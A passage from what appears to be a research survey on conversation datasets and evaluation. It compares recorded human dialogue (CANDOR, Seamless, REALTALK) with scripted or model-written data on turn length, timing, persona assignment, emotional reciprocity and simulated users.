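The tested model also never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. People reviewed samples of the MemLens sessions for natural flow, so the record may be cleaner than one the tested model would have produced. A quiz at the end can't show whether the model repeats itself or gradually drops its persona.

Language models wrote most of these conversations from profiles, which makes them tidier in another way. The model introduces a fact because it is in the profile, and reviewers remove unplanned contradictions. MemRR includes planned references between sessions that make later turns depend on earlier ones. But these references were chosen to be difficult, so the scores don't show how often a real user would cause the same difficulty.

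A quiz on other people's conversations is the right test for some uses, such as a program that takes notes in meetings and has to answer questions about talk it only observed. *H2HMem* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 20 two-person dialogues and five group ones. The best reported system using GPT-4.1-Nano scored 0.58 out of 1. In a sample of failures from three systems, about a third involved confusion about the speakers, such as crediting a remark to the wrong person.

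Conflicting information seemed harder to resolve in groups. A simple retrieval system scored 0.49 on questions about updated facts in two-person dialogues and 0.25 in group dialogues. This is weak evidence, since there were only five group dialogues and the models were small. The test's full name refers to human-to-human interaction, but DeepSeek-V3 wrote the dialogues, using image captions. Zhu and colleagues chose this method to protect privacy, but as a result nobody in these meetings interrupts or talks over anyone else.

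*OmniMemBench* acknowledges that it has not yet tested how well its results carry over to real long-term interactions. Researchers could test this by having a model talk with the same people over several months, then quizzing it on its own conversations and on another model's conversations of equal length. They could also compare its replies in the last session with those of a fresh copy that has only the transcript. If both copies made the same mistakes, the length of the record would be enough to explain them. A quiz on the transcript would not show whether the model had made people less willing to correct it or share new pictures, which could happen even if it had handled the conversation well until then.

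## What recordings and logs of real conversations show

Evidence about pauses, voices and listeners' faces has to come from recordings of people talking, because researchers can't test the effect of removing an input that a dataset never contained.

*The CANDOR corpus* (Reece, Cooney and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of recorded video calls between strangers in the United States. *Seamless Interaction* (Agrawal, Akinyemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger collection from Meta, in which nearly all the pairs sat in the same room. *From Natural Alignment to Conditional Controllability in Multimodal Dialogue* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces MM-DIA, a dataset of clips from films and television. *DSLCMM* (Higashinaka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of Japanese conversations between people and software-controlled animated characters.

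| Recordings | Who is talking | Conversations | Hours | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANDOR | Strangers on video calls | 1,656 | 850 | 31 minutes |
| Seamless, naturalistic part | Strangers, friends and relatives | 47,333 | 2,745 | 3.5 minutes |
| Seamless, improvised part | Mostly actors in roles | 17,406 | 1,320 | 4.5 minutes |
| MM-DIA | Film and television characters | 54,700 | 360 | 24 seconds |
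| DSLCMM | People and 32 dialogue systems | 1,747 | 143 | 4.9 minutes |

Conversations in the Seamless dataset look short because Agrawal and colleagues divided one-hour sessions into 10 to 20 pieces, each with its own prompt. The same two people talk for much longer than 3.5 minutes, but they change the subject with each new prompt.

### Turns in a half-hour call

The number of turns in a CANDOR call depends on what counts as one. Reece and colleagues wrote several programs to divide the calls into turns. The simplest starts a new turn whenever the other person makes a sound, and gives an average of 440.7 turns of 2.22 seconds each. This is probably the count per speaker, because that many turns would fill only half a call:

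440.7 × 2.22 seconds ≈ 978 seconds, or 16.3 minutes

A whole call would then have about 880 turns. Another of their programs changes the turn only after the speaker finishes a sentence, which lowers the total to about 320. Fehr, Beauregard and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical laws and linguistics differ in naturalistic video and fictional conversations*, used a third method on the same calls and counted 191. Even the lowest figure is almost ten times the 20 turns in a VisDial dialogue.

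Long conversations can also have patterns that short ones can't. *Pink noise in dyads' semantic similarity trajectories predicts conversation enjoyment* studies how the similarity in meaning between turns rises and falls over a CANDOR call. Pink noise is a mixture of slow drifts and quick changes, with the slow ones stronger. To check that the pattern came from the order of the turns, the study repeated the calculation after shuffling them. A three-turn conversation has only two pairs of neighboring turns, too few to show any such pattern.

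### Pauses, overlaps and listeners' responses

In CANDOR, the median time between one person stopping and the other starting was 80 milliseconds. About 52% of speaker changes had a gap, with a median length of 380 milliseconds. In the other 48%, the next speaker started a median of 410 milliseconds before the last one had finished. People need longer than 80 milliseconds to react and produce a reply, so Reece and colleagues conclude that listeners must predict when a turn will end.

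Among people who usually left a gap before replying, those with longer gaps had partners who enjoyed the call less. Among people who usually overlapped their partner's speech, the length of the overlap was not clearly related to the partner's enjoyment. The gaps may not have caused the lower enjoyment, since a dull conversation could also make people slower to reply.

Listeners also respond without taking over the conversation, by saying things like "yeah", "mhm" and "wow", which researchers call backchannels. CANDOR has about 1,000 backchannel words per hour of talk, and "yeah" accounts for nearly 40% of backchannels. Listeners produced at least one backchannel during 65.5% of turns of five words or more. Image-Chat has no comparable responses because its speakers never talked live.

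Reece and colleagues asked people to rate their partners as conversationalists, then compared the top and bottom quarters on six features. The top quarter spoke slightly faster, varied their loudness more from turn to turn and spoke with more intensity. While listening, they looked happy more often, nodded in more turns (by 4 percentage points) and shook their heads in more turns (by 3 points). They also mixed turns that introduced new material with turns that stayed close to what their partner had just said. Only that last feature can be measured from a plain transcript. Measuring speaking speed requires timestamps, loudness and intensity require sound, and facial expressions and head movements require video.

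The differences are small, and software measured them. The nod detector missed many nods, and the program that rated vocal intensity was trained on actors reading simple sentences.

A transcript can also make a speaker's behavior hard to explain. *Eyebrow movements as signals of communicative problems in human face-to-face interaction* examines Dutch conversations in which listeners raised or furrowed their eyebrows when they had trouble following. In some cases the listener said nothing, yet the speaker seemed to treat the movement as a request to clarify, though the paper presents this as a preliminary observation. In a transcript, the speaker would appear to rephrase a sentence for no reason. Adding a photograph of what they were discussing wouldn't help, because it wouldn't show the listener's face.

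CANDOR's callers were an unusual group, all willing to be filmed talking to a stranger for about $15. About 15,000 people completed the first survey, but only about 3,500 had a conversation that Reece and colleagues could process. The researchers removed calls in which someone appeared on camera without having consented, such as a child brought over to say hello. Friends talking in a kitchen would probably have more interruptions and more shared history.

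### Predicting who will speak next

Newer tests measure whether a model can manage this timing. *Exploring Multimodal Turn-Taking Cues in Face-to-Face Conversation using Voice Activity Projection* (Berner, Åström and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on part of Seamless to predict who will be speaking over the next two seconds. The model divides those two seconds into four periods. Each of the two people can be speaking or silent in each period, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations, and the model gives each one a probability.

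They then scored it on three tasks. The first was to predict, after a silence, whether the same person would continue speaking. The second was to predict from the first 200 milliseconds of an utterance whether it would last less than 1.5 seconds, as a backchannel would. The third was to detect an upcoming change of speaker while the current speaker was still talking. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, so guessing scores 50.

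| Input | Same speaker or change | Short or long utterance | Change coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 76.4 | 84.1 | 63.9 |
| Sound, face, gaze and body | 78.3 | 85.3 | 65.1 |
| Sound and facial movements | 77.5 | 84.9 | 64.0 |
| Sound, gaze and head direction | 76.2 | 84.0 | 62.5 |
| Sound, body and hands | 75.5 | 84.0 | 63.6 |

Visual information adds between one and two points, a statistically significant but small gain. Most of it comes from the face. For example, speakers smiled more just before giving up the turn than just before continuing. Gaze didn't help without the facial measurements, though the software estimated it badly when something partly hid the eyes. The recordings were also clean, with a separate channel for each person, and Berner and colleagues expect visual information to help more in a noisy room.

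The first task also leaves out much of what makes timing difficult. It counts a change of speaker only if there is a silence of at least 100 milliseconds, with only one person speaking in the second before it and only one in the second after. In the naturalistic half of Seamless, 1.41 changes per minute met these conditions. CANDOR has nearly half a million changes in 850 hours, or between nine and ten a minute, and the speakers overlap in almost half of them. The two collections differ, but the task clearly covers only the most orderly changes. The scores may also be too high, because some pairs of speakers appear in both the training and test recordings.

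*TurnNat* (2026) alters the timing of real clips from Seamless in one place, keeping the words and voices the same. A program that scores conversations should then rate the original as more natural than the altered copy. A program given only a plain transcript could do no better than chance, because the two versions would be identical. VisDial and Image-Chat can't be used for this kind of test because they have no timing to alter.

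*DyaPlex* (2026) describes a model that speaks, listens and moves an animated body at the same time. On one of the paper's measures, any model that can't receive the user's movements scores 0% by definition, so that score is not evidence that the model's conversations are worse. The movement scores also leave out the face and fingers, although the face was the most useful visual cue in Berner and colleagues' experiments.

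When three or more people talk, a model must also work out who is being addressed and who should answer. In *Multi-Party Conversational Agents*, Sapkota, Shah and colleagues (2025) found little research that uses sound or video to choose whom to address or to write replies in groups. *TEIDAN* (2026) contains less than ten hours of spontaneous three-person discussions, recorded in several languages, compared with more than 4,000 hours of two-person talk in Seamless.

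### Acted and spontaneous speech

Agrawal and colleagues used actors for about a third of Seamless because some behavior, such as bullying, rarely occurs in a laboratory or would be unethical to provoke. In one improvised scene, a humble citizen questions a confident council member about a zoning law. In the naturalistic part, one person might have to describe a time when someone criticized them unfairly, while the partner responds however feels natural.

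Even this part is only partly spontaneous. A moderator started and stopped each conversation and kept people away from sensitive topics, and a language model wrote some of the prompts. The released recordings also leave out the time between prompts, when people read their instructions or talked about the session. Agrawal and colleagues estimate that timing errors affect about 10% of the conversations, so some recordings don't match the prompts stored with them.

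Which part is more useful depends on the test. *StanceBench* (2026) tests whether models that process sound can judge a speaker's attitude, such as whether they are friendly or hostile, deferential or dominant. It uses the part with actors because their instructions produce attitudes that are rare in ordinary talk. *TurnNat* uses the naturalistic part but leaves out storytelling and charades because such games impose their own timing.

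Berner and colleagues trained one model on each part and tested both models on both parts. On naturalistic conversations, the model trained on actors recognized 64.7% of short utterances as short, compared with 70.5% for the model trained on the naturalistic part. An assistant that mistakes a user's "yeah" for the start of a longer interruption would stop talking. The model trained on actors was better at predicting that the other person would take over after a silence (71.5% compared with 65.7%). These are single results with no significance test, but they suggest that a model trained on actors learns somewhat different patterns of turn-taking.

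Film dialogue is further from ordinary talk. Fehr and colleagues compared CANDOR with film scripts and found that film conversations averaged 14 utterances, while CANDOR calls averaged 191. The real difference is larger, because they had already excluded film conversations with fewer than ten utterances. Interjections such as "wow" and "um" made up 11% of the words in CANDOR and 3% in the scripts. These shares depend on the software, which counted more than twice as many interjections when the researchers removed the punctuation. Actors may also add sounds that aren't in the script.

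### MM-DIA's film clips

Jin and colleagues write that existing multimodal dialogue datasets "suffer from narrow sources and missing modalities", which they attribute to the difficulty of collecting text, sound and video together. Their own clips come from more than 200 films and nine television series, which supply the missing sound and video but are also a narrow source. They say that film and television dialogue has stronger emotion and more closely resembles everyday interaction. The claim about emotion is easy to believe, but the comparison with CANDOR makes the resemblance to everyday interaction doubtful.

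Jin and colleagues report 8.21 turns per clip but only 4.28 changes of speaker, so they evidently count consecutive lines by one person as separate turns. If each uninterrupted contribution counts as one turn, a clip has about 5.3 turns, roughly two more than an Image-Chat test conversation. The clips have much richer material than Image-Chat, but the conversations are still short.

The first test gave speech generators a script and a written description of how the characters should sound. Training on MM-DIA cut the word error rate of one model, Higgs-Audio, from 31.3% to 4.5%. Its average rating from ten listeners for following the description rose from 3.11 to 4.13 out of 5. After the same training, the rating of another model, Dia, rose from 2.50 to 2.88, but its speech became harder to understand. Its word error rate increased from 20.0% to 29.1%.

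In the second test, systems had to infer the style from still images of the scene. In the best approach, a vision-language model described the stills and Higgs-Audio generated speech from that description. Gemini, acting as judge, rated how well the speech fit the style at 3.35 or 3.52, depending on which model wrote the description. Higgs-Audio had scored 4.71 when it worked from MM-DIA's written descriptions.

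Most of the drop probably comes from having to infer the style from pictures. The stills came from more expressive clips, which could be harder, but Higgs-Audio received 4.61 on a set of highly expressive clips when it had labels for the characters' relationship, type of interaction and emotion. A single still for each line can show a frown but not whether it appeared in response to what someone had just said.

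Gemini's ratings are questionable here because it also wrote the style descriptions in MM-DIA. It rated the clips' emotional intensity at 6.76 on average, compared with 5.22 for people. The listeners' ratings in the first test are better evidence.

The third test was to generate video from the dialogue. Jin and colleagues found no system that did this adequately. Systems that worked from text prompts couldn't reliably show who was interacting with whom, and they had no access to the sound the video was supposed to match.

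### Talking to a character on a screen

DSLCMM's conversations come from two competitions in which people spoke with an animated character. In one task, the character had lost an expensive book that the user had lent her, and had to apologize. Although competition rules set the length at four or five minutes, the conversations average about 52 utterances, more than twice the number of turns in VisDial.

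In the first competition, the systems didn't use the user's face or gestures. In the second, software gave them estimates of the user's emotion, head direction, age and gender. Higashinaka and colleagues then compared what the systems did with how users rated them.

In the second competition, more gestures correlated with better ratings, at 0.23 for what the character said but only 0.12 for its gestures and facial expressions. If users were responding to the gestures themselves, the second correlation should be higher. Both correlations may instead exist because the better systems gestured more.

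In CANDOR, longer gaps went with less enjoyment. In free conversation with dialogue systems, however, longer delays went with slightly better ratings for keeping to the topic (a correlation of 0.17), and delay had no significant relationship with any other rating. Higashinaka and colleagues suggest that the slower systems may have produced better replies. Researchers could separate the effects of delay and reply quality by having one system give the same replies after different delays.

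These are recordings of real people using working systems, but the users had assigned topics or roles and didn't bring problems of their own. The language models behind the systems are also several generations old.

### Whether short conversations are realistic

One argument for short datasets is that many real conversations about pictures are short, including those in MMDialog and MPChat. Someone who photographs a parking sign and asks an assistant whether they can park there may need only one answer. A dataset of three-turn conversations is long enough to represent that exchange, and a test with hundreds of turns would imitate it poorly.

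This argument supports using short tests for short tasks, but it applies less well to Image-Chat, which Shuster and colleagues built for engaging, open-ended conversation. The closest recordings of such conversation are in CANDOR. Its calls averaged about 31 minutes, but the instructions required at least 25, so their length isn't proof that people naturally chat for half an hour.

Public logs of people sending pictures to chatbots, such as VisionArena and WildVision, come from sites where visitors compare models and vote for the better reply. The requests are real, but a visitor who wants to compare two models has a reason to stop after one answer, and may ask a trick question whose answer they already know. Someone using an assistant to repair a bicycle would have more reason to send a second photograph and say that the chain still slips.

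A log also can't show why a conversation ended. The user may have been satisfied, given up or continued in another app. If short conversations often end because the assistant failed, a dataset built to match their length leaves out the turns in which a better assistant would have recovered.

Average length can mislead as well. Suppose that 90 of 100 conversations have two turns and the other ten have 40:

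average length = (90 × 2 + 10 × 40) / 100 = 5.8 turns

share of turns in long conversations = 400 / 580 ≈ 69%

Nine out of ten conversations are the minimum length, but the longer ones contain more than two thirds of the turns. A dataset of only typical conversations would therefore leave out most of the replies an assistant has to give.

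## Assigned personalities compared with how people adapt to each other

An Image-Chat speaker who opens with a kind remark is about as likely to get a partner assigned to be angry as one who opens with an insult. Shuster and colleagues drew both style traits at random, so the second speaker's trait can't depend on anything the first speaker writes. Let z₁ and z₂ be the two traits and x₁ the opening remark. If all 215 traits are equally likely, then for every z₂ other than z₁:

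p(z₂ | z₁, x₁) = 1/214

The remark x₁ makes no difference. The two speakers never get the same trait, so their traits are very slightly dependent. Identifying one trait out of 215 takes log₂ 215, or about 7.75 bits, and knowing the partner's trait supplies log₂(215/214), or about 0.007 bits. This dependence is the opposite of reciprocity, because a sweet speaker never meets another sweet speaker.

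A model trained on this data can learn how a skeptical person would answer a remark, but not whether the remark calls for skepticism, because the traits were assigned at random rather than chosen in response to what was said. Hiding the trait from the model wouldn't help, since it would then have to average over every trait that could have been assigned.

Giving TransResNet the speaker's assigned trait added 12.5 points to recall@1 on the second turn and almost as much on the third. By the third turn, the history includes a remark the same speaker wrote with that trait, which might reveal it. That one remark apparently gave the model little information about the speaker's manner.

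### Adapting within a fixed trait

People can still adapt their replies while keeping to a trait. In one training conversation, a speaker with the trait "fearful" hears a noise outdoors. The "miserable" partner answers that it was probably a wolf coming to eat them "because you talk too much", responding to the speaker's fear with a complaint. Shuster and colleagues had asked workers to be engaging to the other speaker as well as to play their parts, which encouraged them to adapt in this way.

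The dataset assigns personality traits because earlier work had found that they led to more creative image captions. Drawing the traits at random also guarantees variety and separates the effect of a trait from the effects of the photograph and the partner. In ordinary conversation, skeptical replies tend to follow doubtful claims, so a model trained on it might confuse being skeptical with discussing doubtful things. A model trained on randomly assigned traits can more easily take on whichever manner a designer or user requests.

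Random traits could also help researchers measure reciprocity. The first speaker was assigned a trait such as sweet or childish at random, so if humble partners answered sweet and childish speakers systematically differently, they would be responding to the first speaker's behavior. Most of the 46,010 trait combinations are too rare to compare. But grouping the traits as positive, neutral or negative leaves nine combinations, and at least 84,540 training conversations have a second turn, an average of more than 9,000 per combination. Researchers could check whether people assigned positive traits write colder replies to negative partners. The result would apply to online workers playing parts, but it would show how much a fixed trait prevents people from adapting.

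### Assigned facts and real posts

The personas assigned in PersonaChat, a text-only dataset, list facts about a speaker rather than describe a manner. For *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018), Zhang, Dinan and colleagues had online workers write 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences, such as "I have four children". They then paired other workers, gave each a different persona at random and asked them to get to know each other. In an early trial, people talked too much about themselves, so the researchers added an instruction to ask questions as well as answer them. The 10,907 conversations average about 15 turns.

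Random assignment matters less for facts, such as having four children, because they don't change with the conversation partner. The partner should still affect which facts come up and when. In one conversation, the speaker with four children learns that the partner has none and jokes that the partner gets to keep all the popcorn.

*Partner Matters!* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested how much each speaker's persona helps a model pick the next reply from 20 candidates. The table gives recall@1 for the paper's best model. Random guessing would score 5%.

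| Information given to the model | Recall@1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Partner's persona | 20.6 |
| Speaker's own persona | 50.6 |
| Dialogue history | 70.7 |
| History and partner's persona | 71.2 |
| History and speaker's own persona | 84.3 |

Once the model has the conversation history, the partner's persona adds only half a point, probably because the partner has already mentioned the relevant facts. The speaker's own persona adds 13.6 points, since it can contain facts the speaker is about to reveal. These results don't show how speakers adjust their tone, because the personas consist mainly of facts and tastes.

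MPChat's speakers chose which conversations to join, and their personas come from their earlier posts. A speaker's persona can therefore be related to the conversation in a way that random assignment prevents. For example, someone who had posted pictures of rockets might join a discussion about a launch.

Annotators also marked whether replies drew on the persona, so a model could learn when people bring up their own experiences. But the dataset can't show how often people do this, because Ahn and colleagues deliberately included similar numbers of conversations with and without such replies. It also doesn't record whether the same person becomes warmer or more guarded with a different partner.

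### The source for the claim that people reciprocate

Sundar and Heck claim that people reciprocate a partner's personality. The paper they cite for this, *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018), is about responding to feelings.

Rashkin and colleagues asked 810 online workers to choose emotion words, such as "proud" or "afraid", and describe times they had felt that way. The workers then talked about these situations with listeners, who saw neither the emotion words nor the descriptions. The dataset, EmpatheticDialogues, has 24,850 conversations averaging 4.31 turns. Human judges rated models that used it as more empathetic than models trained only on internet conversations.

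Rashkin and colleagues didn't measure anyone's personality. In each conversation, one person described a situation and the other responded, so the design wasn't suited to testing whether two people grow more alike. Their work supports the idea that people can recognize and acknowledge a partner's feelings, but not that they match a partner's personality.

The listeners seldom talked about themselves in return. Welivita and Pu (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations*, labeled 521 of the listeners' sentences by hand. Questions made up 24.4% and acknowledgments 22.5%, while only 3.8% described the listener's own experience. The instructions asked the workers to show empathy, so these responses weren't fully spontaneous.

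Welivita and Pu then used a classifier to label the entire dataset. It labeled most speaker turns with an emotion and most listener turns with a purpose, such as questioning or consoling. Part of this difference comes from the training material, because the classifier learned emotions from the speakers' written descriptions and purposes from the listeners' replies. It may have been recognizing which role a sentence came from. The hand labels are better evidence, although a single annotator assigned them.

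### Mood, style and personality

Whether people adapt to each other depends on whether the change is in mood, style or personality. A mood is a passing feeling, and a style is a way of wording or delivering what one says. A personality is a set of lasting tendencies, so one conversation is unlikely to change it much. People can still act differently with different partners without a change in personality. *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality* describes a workplace study in which employees acted less extraverted and agreeable with supervisors and peers than with customers.

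Adapting to someone can also mean doing the opposite of what they do. *Attachment Manifestations in Daily Interpersonal Interactions* explains the principle of complementarity, which holds that people tend to respond to warmth with warmth but to dominance with submission.

*Variance Decomposition of the Continuous Assessment of Interpersonal Dynamics (CAID) system* reports how parents and teenagers responded to each other from moment to moment. The correlation was 0.24 for warmth (standard error 0.20) and −0.56 for dominance (standard error 0.23). The evidence is reasonably clear for dominance, but the true correlation for warmth could be zero. Because the correlation for dominance was negative, a model trained on speakers who all copied their partners would learn the wrong response to dominance.

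Conversation partners' moods do tend to match. In *Why Do You Make Us Feel Good?*, speed-dating partners' positive feelings after their dates correlated at 0.58 and their negative feelings at 0.33. This could be emotional contagion, in which one person catches another's mood. But an awkward date could also have put both partners in a bad mood without either catching it from the other.

Researchers often measure style by function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, which people choose with little conscious thought. *Interpersonal coordination in communication* gives the usual formula for language style matching, or LSM. For one category of words, with X₁ and X₂ as the two speakers' counts:

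LSM = 1 − |X₁ − X₂| / (X₁ + X₂ + 0.0001)

If one speaker uses 60 articles and the other 40, the score is 1 − 20/100, or 0.80. A pair's overall score is the average over eight categories. According to *Language, agency, and deliberation*, higher scores were associated with stronger mutual interest in speed-dating and predicted stability in established relationships. But two people who have never spoken to each other could also score well, because most people use articles and pronouns at similar rates.

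Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, studied 1,319 logged conversations between people and GPT-4o. They compared each turn with the partner's previous turn and with a random turn from another conversation. The model adapted to users' style almost immediately and then leveled off, while users gradually moved toward the model's use of personal pronouns.

In 500 phone calls between people, the speakers' styles became less similar over time. The decline was statistically significant within the calls (p = 0.022) but just short of significant when compared with the random turns (p = 0.055). Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have been settling into different roles, with one telling a story and the other listening.

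An experiment on self-disclosure, or telling someone personal things about oneself, can provide stronger evidence of reciprocity than a correlation between two speakers, because the experimenter controls what one side discloses. *Disclosure decisions* describes an experiment in which a computer displayed a message about itself before each question. For example, before the question about the person's biggest disappointment in life, the computer displayed a message that it could run at 266 MHz but was rarely used to its full potential. People disclosed more when they saw these messages than when they saw only the questions.

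Disclosure between people is also associated with closeness. In *Gender-specific interpersonal neural synchronization during same-gender closeness-building interactions among strangers*, 124 participants moved from small talk through three sets of more personal conversation. Their closeness rose substantially (effect size η² = 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1), though part of the rise may come from spending more time together. *Socially Anxious Individuals Get a Second Chance After Being Disliked* reports a correlation of 0.60 between how much people disclosed and how much their likability increased. That result concerns one person's disclosures and doesn't show that the partner disclosed in return.

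A persona that stays the same with every partner can capture only a person's general habits, not how they treat particular people differently. In *One-size-fits-all or friend-specific?*, general habits explained 13% to 22% of the variation in the support people gave friends, while the particular friendship explained 34% to 62%. The effect of the particular friendship is not all reciprocity, since someone may be especially generous to one friend without getting the same in return.

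### REALTALK's three weeks of conversation

Each of REALTALK's ten participants chatted with two others, so Lee and colleagues could compare the same person's behavior with different partners. The participants were 18 to 25 years old and lived in the United States. They were asked to write as if to a friend and get personal from time to time, but they could make things up, so some of the events and feelings they described may be invented.

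Lee and colleagues compared these chats with LoCoMo's model-written dialogues. Classifiers trained on tweets labeled each message with one of 11 emotions and scored its intimacy, and GPT-4o-mini rated its empathy from 0 to 6. The people expressed a wider range of emotions and differed more from one another, while the model-written speakers were uniformly empathetic, even about negative topics. Lee and colleagues also conclude that intimacy grew gradually between people but started high in the model-written dialogues.

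They give detailed figures for eight of the ten human conversations. The table has one figure for each speaker. Emotion diversity is the entropy −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the share of the speaker's messages with emotion x. It is 0 if a speaker always has the same emotion and 3.46 if all 11 emotions are equally common. Alignment is the share of the speaker's messages that have the same emotion as the partner's corresponding message. The last column gives the change in intimacy per session, in thousandths of a point.

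| Conversation | Emotion diversity | Emotion alignment | Empathy | Intimacy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.11, 1.15 | 0.74, 0.67 | 3.23, 3.53 | +0.6, +0.5 |
| B | 1.04, 1.27 | 0.59, 0.70 | 3.19, 3.20 | −0.1, −0.1 |
| C | 1.33, 1.53 | 0.62, 0.55 | 2.80, 2.29 | +1.0, +1.0 |
| D | 2.08, 2.41 | 0.29, 0.38 | 2.35, 1.43 | −0.3, 0.0 |
| E | 2.21, 2.41 | 0.36, 0.40 | 1.54, 1.50 | −0.2, −0.4 |
| F | 2.53, 2.32 | 0.39, 0.26 | 0.92, 1.29 | −0.4, −0.3 |
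| G | 2.63, 2.61 | 0.35, 0.26 | 0.87, 1.32 | −0.1, −0.4 |
| H | 2.74, 2.62 | 0.24, 0.24 | 0.92, 1.86 | +0.1, −0.4 |

Of the 16 changes in intimacy, ten are negative, five are positive and one is zero, so these figures don't support a general rise. Conversations A and C have the clearest increases, and one person took part in both. The largest increase totals only about 0.02 points over 21 sessions.

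Conversations A, B and C also have the narrow range of emotions and high empathy that Lee and colleagues associate with language models. All three come from the same group of four participants, while the other five conversations come from two groups of three. The groups differ so much that recruiting a few different people could have changed the comparison with LoCoMo.

### What emotional alignment measures

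Lee and colleagues treat emotional alignment as a sign that speakers are in step with each other. For a speaker s with partner p:

alignment(s) = Σ over k of 1(Eₛ,ₖ = Eₚ,ₖ) / Nₛ

Here Eₛ,ₖ is the emotion of the speaker's message k, Eₚ,ₖ is the emotion of the partner's corresponding message, and Nₛ is the number of messages the speaker sent. The indicator function 1 equals 1 when the two emotions match and 0 otherwise.

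The formula doesn't correct for chance. Suppose two people are each cheerful in 80% of their messages and neutral in the rest, and take no notice of each other. Two others spread their messages evenly over five emotions:

two cheerful people: 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

two people with varied emotions: 5 × 0.2² = 0.20

Neither pair has adapted, but the cheerful pair scores more than three times as high. The REALTALK results follow this pattern, as alignment was highest in the three conversations where emotions varied least. The speakers in H may have adapted to each other more than those in A, even though H scored much lower.

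Subtracting the matches expected by chance would help, as would comparing each message with random messages from other conversations. But the score would still count only identical emotions. If someone answers an angry message calmly to settle an argument, that counts as a failure to align. The score also doesn't show who adapted to whom, or whether both people were reacting to the same news.

The emotion labels add further uncertainty because the classifiers were trained on public tweets, which may use different jokes, slang and signs of affection than private chats. GPT-4o-mini may also rate explicit sympathy as more empathetic than a short reply that a friend would understand.

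### One person with two partners

Some REALTALK participants behaved noticeably differently with different partners. One asked clarifying or follow-up questions in 27% of messages to one partner and 15% to another, whereas another participant's rates were 4% and 5%. Of the measures, the change in intimacy over time varied most from partner to partner, which Lee and colleagues interpret as evidence that building rapport depends on the pair.

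Two partners per participant are too few to establish this. *ARRMA* describes designs that can separate a speaker's habits, the partner's influence and the effect of the pair. One requires groups of at least four in which everyone interacts with everyone else, so REALTALK's groups of three are too small. Its group of four fits another design, in which people are split into two sets and talk only to those in the other set, but two people per set provide very little data. Differences between a participant's conversations could also come from a harder week or less interesting topics in one of them.

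Lee and colleagues also tested whether a person's manner carried over to a new partner. They trained a model on each participant's chat with one partner and had it continue that participant's chat with the other. Training raised the model's accuracy at predicting whether a message would contain a clarifying or follow-up question from 40% to 62%, and reduced its average error in empathy from 1.80 to 1.24 points.

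The improvement suggests that some habits are stable, but it may also come from learning how young people text in general. Comparison with a model trained on a different participant's messages would have helped distinguish these explanations. Training did not improve the match in intimacy, and Lee and colleagues attribute this to intimacy arising between two people. More conversation history didn't consistently help either, so a longer record wasn't enough for a model to reproduce how a person adapts.

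### Whether an assistant should reciprocate

Lee and colleagues argue that uniformly high empathy doesn't make language models more human-like, and recommend tailoring them to individuals. But an assistant that faithfully imitated people's responses would sometimes respond badly. According to the principle of complementarity, cold behavior invites a cold response, so a person might well answer a hostile message coldly. Rashkin and colleagues warn that models trained on internet conversations could pick up the aggressive and callous replies found there.

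Research on how people adapt to each other doesn't settle what a helper should do. *The Effects of Psychotherapist's and Clients' Interpersonal Behaviors* notes that many studies link complementary behavior to satisfaction in relationships, while another theory favors similarity. Few studies have examined professional helpers. Even if mutual coldness were common in ordinary relationships, it would be a poor model for an assistant whose user is angry because a repair has failed twice. The assistant could instead acknowledge the failure and change the plan.

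Welivita and Pu draw on neuroscience research that distinguishes compassion, meaning concern for someone and a wish to help, from taking on the other person's distress. They see signs of shared distress in a conversation about a rotten cheeseburger, where the listener ends up disgusted too. Sharing someone's disgust at a bad meal does little harm, but sharing more intense feelings can lead a listener to avoid the subject. Welivita and Pu propose that a chatbot first choose a purpose, such as questioning or consoling, and then write a suitable reply. The chatbot's manner would then depend on the user's feelings without copying them.

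Reciprocal self-disclosure could also work against users. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, personal disclosures by a conversational agent increased users' sense of intimacy (partial η² = 0.10) but had no significant effect on trust. Deep disclosures increased intimacy no more than light ones. *Disclosure decisions* describes reciprocity as a persuasion technique that can bypass people's usual weighing of costs and benefits. If an assistant invents a disappointment of its own, the user may respond by revealing something they would otherwise have kept private.

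More realistic recordings alone would therefore not teach an assistant when to reciprocate. They would show how people respond to anger, sadness and confidences, but someone would still have to judge which of those responses an assistant should learn.

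## Tests with fixed and changing simulated users

Replay scoring can't measure how a reply affects the other speaker, so many tests now have a language model play the user. The model receives a goal and a persona, such as an impatient customer who wants to exchange a jacket, and answers whatever the assistant writes. If a reply is confusing, the simulated user can ask what it meant. But the persona normally stays the same for the whole conversation, so simulated users have the same fixed personality that Sundar and Heck objected to in Image-Chat.

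Researchers fix the simulated user's persona to make scores comparable. If one assistant gets a patient customer and another gets an irritable one, their scores may differ because of the customers. An improvising user also behaves differently depending on which model plays the part. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn in *UserSWE*, a test of coding agents, that with such a user "one task stops being the same task across two evaluations".

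Let zₜ be the user's persona at turn t and rₜ the assistant's reply. The next persona can come about in three ways:

fixed: zₜ₊₁ = zₜ

scripted: zₜ₊₁ = the next entry in a sequence chosen beforehand

responsive: zₜ₊₁ = g(zₜ, rₜ)

Here g is a rule for how the user reacts. The assistant's reply appears only in the responsive formula, so only a responsive persona allows reciprocity. Swapping in a ruder assistant would show whether a test's simulated user is scripted or responsive. A scripted user would go through the same moods as before, while a responsive one might turn cold.

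### How far assigned personas fade

A model's behavior can also move away from its persona while its instructions stay the same, which researchers call persona drift. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) measured this drift in seven models playing eight fictional characters. The models answered questions rather than playing users, but a simulated user is also a model with a persona in its instructions.

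They isolated the effect of length in four steps:

1. They prepared two lists of 102 questions. One interviews the character about matters such as childhood and favorite books. The other contains requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as a recipe for shortbread.
2. Each model answered a whole list in character, then did so again with the questions in a different order.
3. They cut each conversation at ten points, from 0 to 102 rounds.
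4. After each cut, they gave the model the same set of test questions.

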